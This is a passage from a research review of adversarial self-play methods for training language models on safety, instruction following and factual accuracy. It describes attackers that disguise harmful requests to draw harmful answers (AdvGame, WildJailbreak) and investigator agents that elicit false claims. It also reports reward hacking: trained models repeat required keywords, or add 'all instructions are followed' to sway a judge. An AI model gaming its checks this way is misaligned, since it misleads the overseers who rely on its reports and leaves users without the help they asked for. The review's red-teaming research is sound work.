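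| Second round, rewriting prompts with high estimated regret (eva) | 60.1 |

Most of eva's improvement over ordinary training comes from a second round of training on rewritten prompts. Choosing those prompts uniformly accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points, and choosing them by estimated regret adds 2.6. With 500 requests, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of that 2.6 could be chance. The 7.8-point gap between prompts with high and low estimated regret is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that the choice of prompts matters.

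It is less clear that regret is the reason. Favouring prompts with a high average score did almost as well, and so did a variant of eva that used the gap between the best and second-best answers (60.0%), though that gap is a poor measure of how far the solver is from the best achievable score. The poor result for variance is also odd, since variance and spread both measure how much scores differ. Variance may have done worse because it squares the differences, so sampling in proportion to it repeatedly picks the same few prompts.

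Longer answers may also explain part of the gain. On AlpacaEval, another test in which a model compares answers, the raw win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5% after the eva round, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%. A different form of eva, which rewrites prompts continuously during training, improved the length-corrected rate more, from 54.2% to 61.0%, and raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.6% to 62.4%. Ordinary training on six times as many human prompts reached 62.7% on Arena-Hard, so the practical benefit of eva seems to be that it needs fewer human prompts.

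The improvement did not extend to truthfulness. With eva, the TruthfulQA score of the model trained with DPO fell from 34.8% to 34.2%, while that of a model trained with another algorithm rose from 34.2% to 34.6%. A search guided by ArmoRM's scores will find false answers only when those answers score low.

### Falsehoods that leave no spread

Suppose a defender always gives the same false answer to a history question, and the judge scores it 0.1 every time. A correct answer would score 0.9, so the true regret is 0.8. But the estimated regret is zero because all the sampled scores are equal, so the question looks like an impossible prompt. If the judge makes the same factual error and scores the answer 0.9, the question looks easy instead.

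This can happen even if the defender isn't perfectly consistent. If it gives the correct answer 1% of the time, six samples will include a correct answer in only about 6% of cases, and even sixty samples will include one in fewer than half of cases. The estimate is weakest on the errors the defender makes most consistently, which are among those developers would most like to find.

The usual training methods have the same weakness. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *LILO* that common forms of reinforcement learning compare each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. If all the answers get the same reward, every difference is zero and the prompt doesn't change the model. An attacker that used some other means to find a prompt the model always answers falsely would therefore also need to supply a better answer, for instance as a fine-tuning example.

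For tasks that a model either passes or fails, researchers often replace regret with learnability, which is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Learnability is highest when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) proposed training on tasks with high learnability after examining two common estimates of regret in a simulated navigation task. Neither estimate was good at identifying tasks the agent could solve only sometimes, and much of the training went to tasks it had already mastered. Selecting tasks by regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute the true regret, so the fault lay in the estimates.

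Foster and colleagues applied learnability to language models by choosing mathematics problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others. This raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and the models needed between a third and two thirds of the steps to match the best result of ordinary training. That is good evidence for selecting prompts of intermediate difficulty, but the method still ignores a prompt that the model always answers falsely, because its success rate is $p=0$.

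PAIRED could partly distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones, because its second agent might succeed where the first always failed. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) takes a similar approach with R-Zero, a system in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them without an answer key. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the question writer most when about half of the solver's answers match it. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a reward for disagreement among three solvers: one Qwen model at two levels of randomness, and a small Llama model. Compared with R-Zero, average accuracy was 1.34 points higher on competition problems and slightly lower on easier ones. The new version had an extra round of question writing, which may account for some of the gain. Disagreement between models also can't reveal a misconception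 that they share, and models trained on similar text probably share many.

### Spread with nothing to learn

A noisy judge causes the opposite error. Suppose all answers to a prompt are equally good, but the judge's scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of six scores will then exceed the worst by about 0.25 on average, and with twenty answers the average gap grows to about 0.37. The estimate then leads the creator to choose a prompt with nothing to learn, and training teaches the solver to prefer an answer that scored higher only by chance.

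Noise also restores some of the reward for impossible prompts. If the judge scores bad answers inconsistently, an impossible prompt will produce a spread of scores. Scoring the same answers again may not help, because a reward model such as ArmoRM normally gives the same text the same score each time. A second judge would help if its errors differed from the first judge's.

The problem probably grows as prompts get harder. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a question writer, a solver and a judge together, using pairs of answers in which one is supposed to be better. As the questions approached the limits of the solver's ability, the answers in each pair became closer in quality. If a judge's errors stay the same size, it will then get more of the comparisons wrong.

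Broken questions can produce the same misleading signal without a noisy judge. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol check whether they were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, and among those the valid share was even lower, at 27.6%. A question with a missing condition tends to draw inconsistent answers, so R-Zero is likely to keep it as a question of suitable difficulty.

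Li and colleagues tested whether training on these questions hurt a model's performance. They trained one model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The model trained on the original set averaged 46.5% on seven mathematics tests, and the model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9%. The comparison isolates the effect of invalid questions fairly well, although the repairs could also have changed the difficulty of some questions.

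Their remedy, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reply "INVALID" when it finds a flaw in a question, and penalises it for rejecting a sound one. The question writer loses reward when more than half of the solver's replies reject its question, and gets no reward for repeating a type of question. After ten rounds, a model trained with R-Quest scored 5.8 points higher in mathematics than it had at the start, while one trained with R-Zero scored 11.6 points lower. R-Quest relied on GPT-5.6-Sol to label the examples from which the solver learned to recognise invalid questions. It makes some impossible prompts possible to answer correctly, because the solver can now reply that the question is flawed. People also want an assistant to point out contradictions and missing details.

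*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) also keeps questions answerable, by building them from a network of known, linked facts. That is harder for open-ended requests, such as writing a speech, which have no single correct answer. For these, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge. One model writes a question and a hint, and a second model answers without the hint. The question writer's reward is based on how much the hint lowers the probability the second model assigns to its own answer. Training then makes the second model favour the answers it gives with hints over those it gives without them.

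This signal could expose a falsehood that the model always repeats, because a hint containing the correct fact should make the usual answer much less likely. However, a false but convincing hint could do the same to a correct answer, and the signal doesn't distinguish the two cases. G-Zero's theoretical guarantee also assumes that answers given with hints are usually better. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the hints helped on balance, but AlpacaEval doesn't test factual accuracy.

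### Over-refusal and AdvGame

Safety training can make a model less helpful by causing over-refusal, which means turning down a safe request, such as how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), because it resembles a harmful one. Self-RedTeam gives the attacker part of its reward for causing such refusals. AdvGame (December 2025) makes causing them the attacker's main aim on benign requests.

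Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) designed AdvGame partly to deal with meaningless answers. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, they argue that a zero-sum game is too easy for the attacker. The attacker wins if a prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. Impossible prompts exploit much the same weakness, which appears here in a game about safety.

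AdvGame therefore gives the attacker a narrower goal. The attacker rewrites each plain request and is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. Deflecting means offering safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. The defender is rewarded for the opposite. Gibberish brings the attacker little reward in either case, so it has to make a harmful request look benign or a benign one look harmful. A judge also checks that each rewrite keeps the original meaning, and a rewrite that fails can't win against one that passes. This check is partly a test of validity, because a faithful rewrite of an answerable request should still be answerable.

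The judge in AdvGame compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time. It sees two of the defender's answers to the same rewritten prompt and picks the one that better complies with a benign request or better deflects a harmful one. It judges them against the plain request, so the attacker's disguise is less likely to mislead it. To evaluate the attacker, it compares the results of two rewrites of the same request. If a judge is too harsh on a whole topic, comparing two answers cancels much of the error. But the judge usually picks a winner even when both answers are equally bad, so comparison doesn't remove noise.

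Paulus and colleagues tested whether comparisons matter on Qwen2.5-7B by having the judge score each answer separately, instead of comparing the answers directly, and preferring the one with the higher score. With separate scores, the share of disguised WildJailbreak requests that drew harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 61.3% to 56.3%. The rewards during training looked better with separate scores, although the two judges' rewards are not directly comparable. They take this mismatch between rewards and test results as a sign of reward hacking, but they do not claim that comparisons are always more robust.

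The main results show the effect on safety, over-refusal and general helpfulness. All figures are percentages. XSTest is a separate collection that includes safe requests with alarming wording.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Compliance with benign requests, WildJailbreak | Compliance with benign requests, XSTest | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 55.5 |
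| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 8.5 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 58.6 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 6.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 41.0 |

AdvGame made both models much safer and improved their Arena-Hard scores. But both models complied less often with WildJailbreak's benign requests, even though the game rewarded the defender for complying with such requests. Compliance fell moderately for Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama. Llama's compliance on XSTest rose slightly, so it did not become more cautious in general. It may have learned to treat the elaborate style of WildJailbreak's prompts as a warning sign.

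In a further experiment on Qwen, 16.6% of answers on WildJailbreak were harmful when the attacker learned only to produce prompts in the right format, compared with 8.5% when it also learned to attack. The win rates on Arena-Hard were almost equal, at 61.8% and 61.3%. An attacker that kept improving therefore made the model safer but not more helpful in general. The gain in helpfulness seems to depend more on the judge, since separate scoring brought the win rate almost back to the original model's.

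## Instruction following, where code can check part of the answer

People often tell an assistant how to answer, for example in under 200 words, as a table, without jargon, or in a friendly tone. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sorts such requirements into two groups. Simple rules can check hard constraints, such as a word limit, a format or a required keyword. Soft constraints, such as style, need a judge that understands the text. Hard constraints suit adversarial prompt search because an attacker can keep writing harder instructions while a program scores the answers with little compute and almost no errors.

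### What the program leaves out

Suppose a user wants a note apologising to a neighbour for last night's noise. The note should have exactly three sentences, use "sorry" at least twice, contain no commas and sound warm. A program can check the first three requirements, but not whether the note sounds warm or is an apology at all.

| Answer | Hard constraints met | Usable note? |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry about the noise last night. We should have turned the music down by eleven. I really am sorry and it won't happen again. | 3 of 3 | Yes |
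| Sorry sorry. Noise noise. Neighbour neighbour. | 3 of 3 | No |
| Dear Sam, I'm sorry about the noise last night. We should have turned the music down by eleven. I really am sorry and it won't happen again. | 2 of 3 | Yes |

The program correctly finds that the second answer meets all three hard constraints and that the third has a comma. But a defender trained only on the program's score has no reason to prefer the first answer to the second, and it learns to prefer the second to the third.

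### SEIF

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, built an adversarial loop for instructions with both kinds of constraint. Copies of one model fill all the roles. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes one of 5,120 plain instructions and adds constraints to it. These are either hard ones, such as a sentence count or a list of forbidden words, or soft ones, such as a tone, an audience or the style of a particular author.
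2. A filter, which is a frozen copy of the defender, rejects contradictory instructions. One example demands a text entirely in lowercase whose second paragraph begins with "Agreement". The filter's prompt tells it to keep instructions that are merely difficult.
3. The defender answers. The judge, another frozen copy of the defender, decides for each constraint whether the answer meets it. An answer that meets three constraints out of five scores 0.6.
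4. The attacker's reward is one minus that score, or zero if the filter rejected the instruction. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker for 13 steps while the defender stays fixed.
5. The updated attacker then writes new instructions, and the defender trains on them with the judge's score as its reward. This takes 39 steps in the first round and 13 in each later round. The improved defender supplies the next round's filter and judge.

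The attacker earns its reward for failure rather than regret, so the filter has to exclude impossible prompts. This is especially important because the attacker can choose "contradictory" soft constraints, such as a five-character quotation of 1,000 words.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after three rounds. IFEval uses programs to check answers to about 500 prompts, while CFBench and FollowBench also cover soft constraints. Meta-Rewarding is an earlier method in which a model judges its own answers and then its own judgements.

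| Training | IFEval (%) | CFBench (%) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 76.6 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| SEIF with an attacker that doesn't learn | 75.9 | 48.0 | 56.1 |
| SEIF without the filter | 75.4 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| SEIF | 78.6 | 51.0 | 59.0 |

Letting the attacker learn added about 3 points on each test. An IFEval score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the agreement between the three tests is stronger evidence than any single result. Without the filter, training made the model slightly worse on CFBench and FollowBench. Across five models, SEIF raised IFEval scores by 2.2 to 5.1 points, and a fourth and fifth round added almost nothing.

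People also preferred SEIF's answers to the original model's in 62.8% of comparisons and the original's in 19.7%. That is fairly good evidence that the defender did more than exploit its judge. But the rating guidelines put constraint satisfaction first, so these preferences are weaker evidence of how useful the answers were.

SEIF's judge is a weak point. It is a language model, even for tasks like counting words, and its verdicts matched human ones only 73–74% of the time. Over the three rounds, the attacker moved from simple demands about sentences and paragraphs to demands about roles, audiences and elaborate formats. This may be because the defender is weaker on those demands or because the judge makes more mistakes on them. Ren and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on instructions from another dataset, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

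Some of the harder instructions also seem worse for users. One seed asks for a sentence about a restaurant and gives its name, its type of food (Indian), its low customer rating and a nearby café. By the third round, the attacker asked for adjectives about the ambience and a clause on the type of Indian cuisine. The seed has no details on either, so a defender that follows the instruction has to make them up. The filter would let this instruction pass because it isn't contradictory.

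### How much the attacker adds

An earlier method from the same group helps separate the attacker's effect from the judge's. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained the same five models on a fixed set of instructions. Programs checked the hard constraints, and a small classifier scored the soft ones. The table compares the IFEval scores.

| Model | Before training (%) | SEIF (%) | Fixed instructions, with code (%) |
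|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.6 | 47.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 83.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 87.1 |

The fixed instructions did better on every model, though only barely on Qwen2.5-7B. On FollowBench, SEIF did better on two models and worse on three. The comparison isn't controlled, because the earlier method used GPT-4o to write its constraints, introduced them one at a time and mixed in mathematics and science problems. Still, it suggests that for hard constraints an accurate judge helps at least as much as an attacker that learns.

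### Code and a reasoning model as joint judges

VerIF, the method of Peng and colleagues, uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether the answer meets all the soft constraints, such as tone. The reward is the average of the two yes-or-no verdicts, so an answer that passes the programs but fails on tone gets 0.5.

VerIF has no attacker. For most of its 22,000 instructions, a language model started from an existing answer and wrote down constraints that the answer already met. Each instruction should therefore have at least one good answer, which is another way to avoid impossible prompts.

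Peng and colleagues then removed parts of the judge. Their starting model was Tülu 3 after fine-tuning only. Multi-IF tests models on conversations in several languages, and its column gives the score on the third turn.

| Judge during training | IFEval (%) | Multi-IF (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
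| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft ones | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Using QwQ instead of programs to check the hard constraints lowered scores by 2 to 3 points. Leaving the soft constraints unchecked lowered them far more, and the CFBench score fell below its starting point. Even on IFEval, where every constraint is hard, the score dropped by almost 10 points. Peng and colleagues think this is because about 78% of the training constraints were soft, so a judge made only of code left most of each instruction unchecked.

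Qwen2.5-72B did worse than QwQ despite having more than twice as many parameters, which fits the earlier evidence that time to check answers can matter more than model size. But computing rewards with QwQ took up about 80% of the time in each training step.

An attacker that invents new kinds of hard constraint also needs new programs to check them. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) had a language model write several programs and test cases for each instruction, then ran the programs on the test cases. It kept test cases that more than half of the programs got right. It also translated the programs back into instructions and compared these with the originals, to catch programs that checked the wrong thing.

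*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop in which programs and a language-model judge check answers. One model adds constraints to an instruction and updates the checks to match, then a second model attempts the instruction several times. If the second model passes too often, the first adds more constraints. If the second hardly ever passes, the first starts again, since the constraints may contradict each other. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) similarly adds a constraint when a model's answers to an instruction no longer differ in quality.

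Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,625 instructions from their loop, and its IFEval score rose from 72.6% to 83.7%. When the instructions weren't selected by difficulty, the score rose only to 79.1%. Searching for suitable instructions therefore seems to help when code checks part of the answer, although neither model in this loop learns the way SEIF's attacker does.

### Constraints that training didn't cover

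A high IFEval score may not mean that a model follows instructions well in general, because the test has only 25 constraint templates and developers often train on the same ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 other constraints that programs can check. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. In 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

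Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that models have learned the familiar constraints rather than the general skill. But they also chose some of the new constraints for their difficulty, which must explain part of the gap. A training experiment is better evidence of overfitting. Models trained with one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, scored lower on limits outside that range than models whose training included those limits.

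They then wrote 29 more constraints for training, each with a program to check it, and used the results of those checks as rewards. Training an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 this way raised its score on IFEval from 81.1% to 92.2% and on IFBench from 25.5% to 44.6%. Within IFBench, scores rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words and from 13.3% to 36.7% on those about sentences. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar constraints, though the model still failed more than half of them. Training on a wider variety of constraints helped, which is a reason to want an attacker that invents new kinds instead of one that chooses mostly from a list.

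The benefit seems narrower for soft constraints. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) found that training on such rewards brought scores for format, punctuation and length close to the maximum, but produced limited gains on constraints that depend on meaning.

### Passing the checks at the user's expense

Better constraint following can make a model less useful. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most, and requires the answer to include words such as "interview" and "shoulder". The right answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, but the trained model just wrote the required words in bold, over and over.

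The training that improved IFBench scores also lowered the score on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests from 33.5% to 21.3%. Pyatkin and colleagues tried scoring answers with a general reward model as well as the checking programs. An answer that passed the programs' checks gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
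|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward from programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The second judge restored most of the lost quality but gave up about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, explain the conflict with Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer:

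$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the answer meets the constraints, and the programs' reward is a proxy for it. The second measures how likely the answer is as a reply to the request alone, which the programs don't check. The last term is the same for every answer. "Sorry sorry. Noise noise. Neighbour neighbour." scores very high on the first term but very low on the second.

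Rewarding the second term directly doesn't work, because the most predictable text is often repetitive. Yoon and colleagues instead propose CALIF. Before training, the model answers each instruction twice, once with the constraints and once without. CALIF then measures how likely each answer is as a reply to the request without constraints. During training, an answer that meets at least one constraint earns a bonus if its likelihood falls between these two values. An answer more predictable than the unconstrained one earns nothing.

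In five versions of models with up to 8 billion parameters, training on programs alone raised the average share of IFBench prompts passed from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Training with CALIF raised the pass rate less, to 34.6%, but kept quality at 4.6. On three other tests, which score answers against written criteria, models trained with CALIF beat the originals on 40 of 45 measures, compared with 14 for models trained on programs alone.

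Similarly, among the strongest current models, those with the highest IFBench scores tended to give the worst answers to the underlying requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well, with a quality score of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because these ratings judge the answer against the request without the constraints. A summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will be worse than an ordinary one. But *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found losses even where the constraints required no change. The study added five constraints, on features such as length and method, to problems that a model had solved, and the model's own solution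 already met all five. GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 90.9% on IFEval, then solved only 50.8% of the programming problems it had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved an average of 91.4% of its problems across mathematics, question answering and programming.

Chance accounts for part of this, since a model may fail a second attempt at any task. As a control, Qi and colleagues lengthened mathematics problems by rewording them, without adding constraints. Six models solved 93–98% of the reworded problems, compared with 87–91% of those with constraints. So the constraints themselves seem to make models worse at the task.

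The obvious fix is to also judge whether the answer does what the user wanted. Guo and colleagues do this with a language model that ignores the detailed constraints and checks only the purpose of the instruction. To test it, they wrote trap instructions that invite cheating. In one, the user requests a blog title in the form "<<title>>", and a model cheats if it returns exactly that text. The check reduced cheating from 14.5% of traps to 7.6%. When programs were the only judge, the rate reached as high as 65.7%. A version trained without the check cheated more but scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model trained with it.

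Using a language model as the judge also reintroduces the risk that an answer can persuade the judge it followed the instructions when it didn't. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that early in training, a model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, until the developers added a criterion against them.

But training on constraints doesn't always make answers worse. After training with VerIF, whose judge also covers soft constraints, Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, while a second model's fell from 16.6% to 15.5%. The damage seems to depend on how much of the instruction the judge covers. Part of the IFBench gain lost by using CALIF or the mixed reward was probably worthless, because an answer made of repeated keywords counts towards it.

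## Factual accuracy, where the attacker knows the answer

A judge of factual accuracy often has no more knowledge than the model it is judging. The usual solution is for the attacker to start with an answer, or with a document that contains one, and write a question that leads to it. The defender gets only the question. The judge gets the defender's reply and the original answer, called the reference answer, and decides whether the two mean the same thing.

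*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example question whose answer is George P. Smith, an Alberta politician who ran a fur-trading store in the early 1900s. The question describes the store and Smith's dealings with indigenous communities but leaves out his name. A judge given the correct answer can see that "George Smith" is right and that "Cornelius Hiebert", another Alberta politician, is wrong, without knowing any Canadian history. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, having the correct answer also let a very small model judge mathematics answers well.

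The attacker doesn't have to be cleverer than the defender either. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, point out that if a model has to solve the problems it writes to get the answers, they can't be too hard for that model. Their method, CHASE, starts from an easy problem with a known answer and hides that answer inside a longer problem. If Jack has 4 pens, the model might add that Jill has three times as many as Jack and ask how many Jill has. The answer, 12, becomes the unstated starting point for another step. Other models check each step separately, which is easier than solving the finished problem. The best of 15 models got only about 40–60% of the problems right across mathematics, programming and questions about long documents.

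### Questions written to fool a model

People wrote adversarial questions before models did. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2019), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues had trivia writers compose quiz questions while seeing a question-answering program's guesses and the words that influenced them. The writers reworded their questions until the program failed, but kept them answerable for people. Dynabench, an online platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, extended the idea to other language tasks. Contributors try to write examples that a model gets wrong but another person gets right.

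According to *CHORD* (2026), TruthfulQA gives each question several incorrect answers as well as several correct ones, and counts a reply as truthful if it agrees with a correct answer and doesn't match an incorrect one. The incorrect answers are mostly popular misconceptions, so an attacker can also use them as targets.

A model can now write such questions from a document. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives the attacker a passage, a question and the faulty reasoning the defender used to answer it. The attacker then writes five new questions meant to cause the same mistake. The passage must fully answer each question, and the wrong reasoning must look simpler than the right reasoning.

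### An attacker without a reference answer

In the early experiment by Casper and colleagues, the attacker did not have the correct answers. It wrote the opening words of a text, GPT-3 continued the text, and classifiers judged whether the continuation was false from its wording alone.

The attacker easily exploited the ready-made CREAK classifiers, but Casper and colleagues had two other main reasons for training their own. Ready-made classifiers had not been trained on the target's output, and the researchers didn't know in advance what they would want to count as false. They settled on obvious falsehoods, which are easier to label than obscure ones and more embarrassing when a model produces them. They also found in GPT-3's output that many statements, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", are neither true nor false, so they added a third label.

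To collect statements, they gave GPT-3 openings such as "A weird fact:" and filtered out the text that looked least like a factual claim. They grouped the rest by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups, so that the labellers would see varied statements. The attacker's reward combined the output of five classifiers trained on the labels with a bonus for varied prompts. Without the bonus, the attacker wrote exactly the same prompt 61 times out of 100.

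The human labels mattered. When ChatGPT labelled the same 20,000 statements, it marked as false only about a quarter of those that people had. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels were again easy to exploit, but the text they rewarded had no apparent tendency to be false.

The attacker did better with the classifiers trained on human labels, but the evidence for this is fairly weak because the same classifiers supplied the reward and measured its success. The labelled data also hardly covered American politics, the subject the attacker settled on. Of the statements people had marked as false, none mentioned Republicans and one mentioned Democrats. Casper and colleagues infer that the classifiers had learned to recognise political falsehoods without being shown many. But the attacker would also have moved to politics if the classifiers tended to label any unfamiliar political text as false.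 Human labels for a sample of the final outputs would help decide between these explanations.

### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) paired TruthfulQA's questions with its incorrect answers to make 3,600 rubrics. For one rubric, the judge checks whether a reply supports the claim that veins look blue because of deoxygenated blood. The attacker, which they call an investigator, has to write a prompt that elicits such a reply from the target. The judge only has to recognise the claim, so it doesn't need the correct explanation.

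The search has two stages:

1. One model writes a reply that would satisfy the rubric.
2. Another model writes a prompt that is likely to make the target give that reply.

To train the second model, Li and colleagues ran the target on many ordinary prompts and taught the second model to guess each prompt from the target's reply. They then used DPO to favour prompts that made the wanted reply more probable. In later rounds, they penalised prompts that earlier rounds would have produced, so the search would find new approaches. In a separate experiment, searching for a prompt directly from the rubric was no better than the model's starting point.

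An investigator succeeds on a rubric if at least one of 25 prompts works.

| Investigator | Success within 25 tries (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained only to guess prompts from replies | 81.7 |
| After one round of DPO | 83.7 |
| Second round | 84.9 |
| Third round | 84.4 |
| All three rounds combined | 85.2 |

The investigator achieved most of this success before it had learned to attack. Allowing 25 tries also makes the 85% figure look more dramatic than it is. If each try had the same independent chance of working, about 7% per try would be enough to reach it.

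As with Best-of-N, repeated tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly accepted 2% of harmless replies would produce false successes on about 40% of rubrics even if the target made no mistakes. In this experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the judge that supplied the reward. The judge compares a reply with a given claim and doesn't have to know the truth, which makes using the same model for both roles less circular. But a model of this size probably misreads some replies, and Li and colleagues report some reward hacking of their language-model judges.

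### Is a vampire story a factual error?

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can produce a false alarm. In one published example, the wrong answer is that matadors wave red capes because red angers bulls. The investigator generates an ordinary question about which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull. The target's reply, that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to attack, is wrong about colour.

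In another example, the wrong answer is that a person bitten by a vampire turns into one. The investigator writes as someone who has just been bitten and feels their blood "being rewritten from the inside out". The target replies that the transformation is beginning and that vampire saliva contains an enzyme that alters DNA.

The prompt looks like the opening of a horror story. If the user wants a story, the target has done what they wanted, and the enzyme is part of the fiction, not a factual error. If the user sincerely believes what they wrote, the reply is false and possibly harmful, and a good answer would address the bite and say that vampires don't exist. We can't tell from the prompt alone which the user meant, but fiction seems much more likely.

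The judge was right that the reply supports the claim. But the reference answer belongs to a different question, "Is it possible to get turned into a vampire?", which the investigator could replace with a request for fiction. The investigator could also tell the target to repeat a false sentence, a trick Li and colleagues found when they trained investigators to draw out exact strings. The 85% therefore measures how often the investigator obtained the wanted content, and the share of factual errors could be much lower. Training a defender on all of these "failures" might teach it to interrupt stories with corrections.

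One remedy is to let the attacker change a question's wording but not its meaning, as AdvGame does with harmful and benign requests. Another is to have the judge first decide whether the prompt is a request for facts. Either would rule out the vampire prompt and leave the matador prompt mostly intact.

### Search Self-play

Lu and colleagues start from the right answer instead, and add a check that the question leads to it. One model plays both the attacker and the defender, and in both roles it can search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. A round goes as follows:

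1. The attacker receives one of 50,000 answers taken from public training sets. It searches for related facts and writes a question.
2. Simple rules remove questions that contain the answer, are very short or involved no searching.
3. A checker, by default the larger Qwen2.5-32B, receives the question and the documents the attacker found, with four unrelated documents mixed in. The question survives only if the checker can get the known answer from these documents without searching.
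4. The defender tries the question five times. It can search, but it doesn't receive the attacker's documents.
5. A language-model judge compares each reply with the known answer. The defender earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the attacker earns the share of attempts that failed.

The attacker is rewarded for failure rather than regret, but the two are close for questions that pass the check, because some reply to each should earn full marks.

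Lu and colleagues tested the models on seven sets of questions with known answers. The table gives the average share of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Before (%) | After Search Self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first training only | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| Search-R1-7B, already trained to search | 53.9 | 55.7 |
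| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |

The large gain in the first row probably comes mostly from the model learning to use the search tool and answer in the right format, since ordinary instruction training takes the same model to 41.5%. Stronger models gained less, but every model improved on all seven tests. Some of the 50,000 answers came from the training sets of two of the tests, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the gains on the other five are better evidence that the skill carries over.

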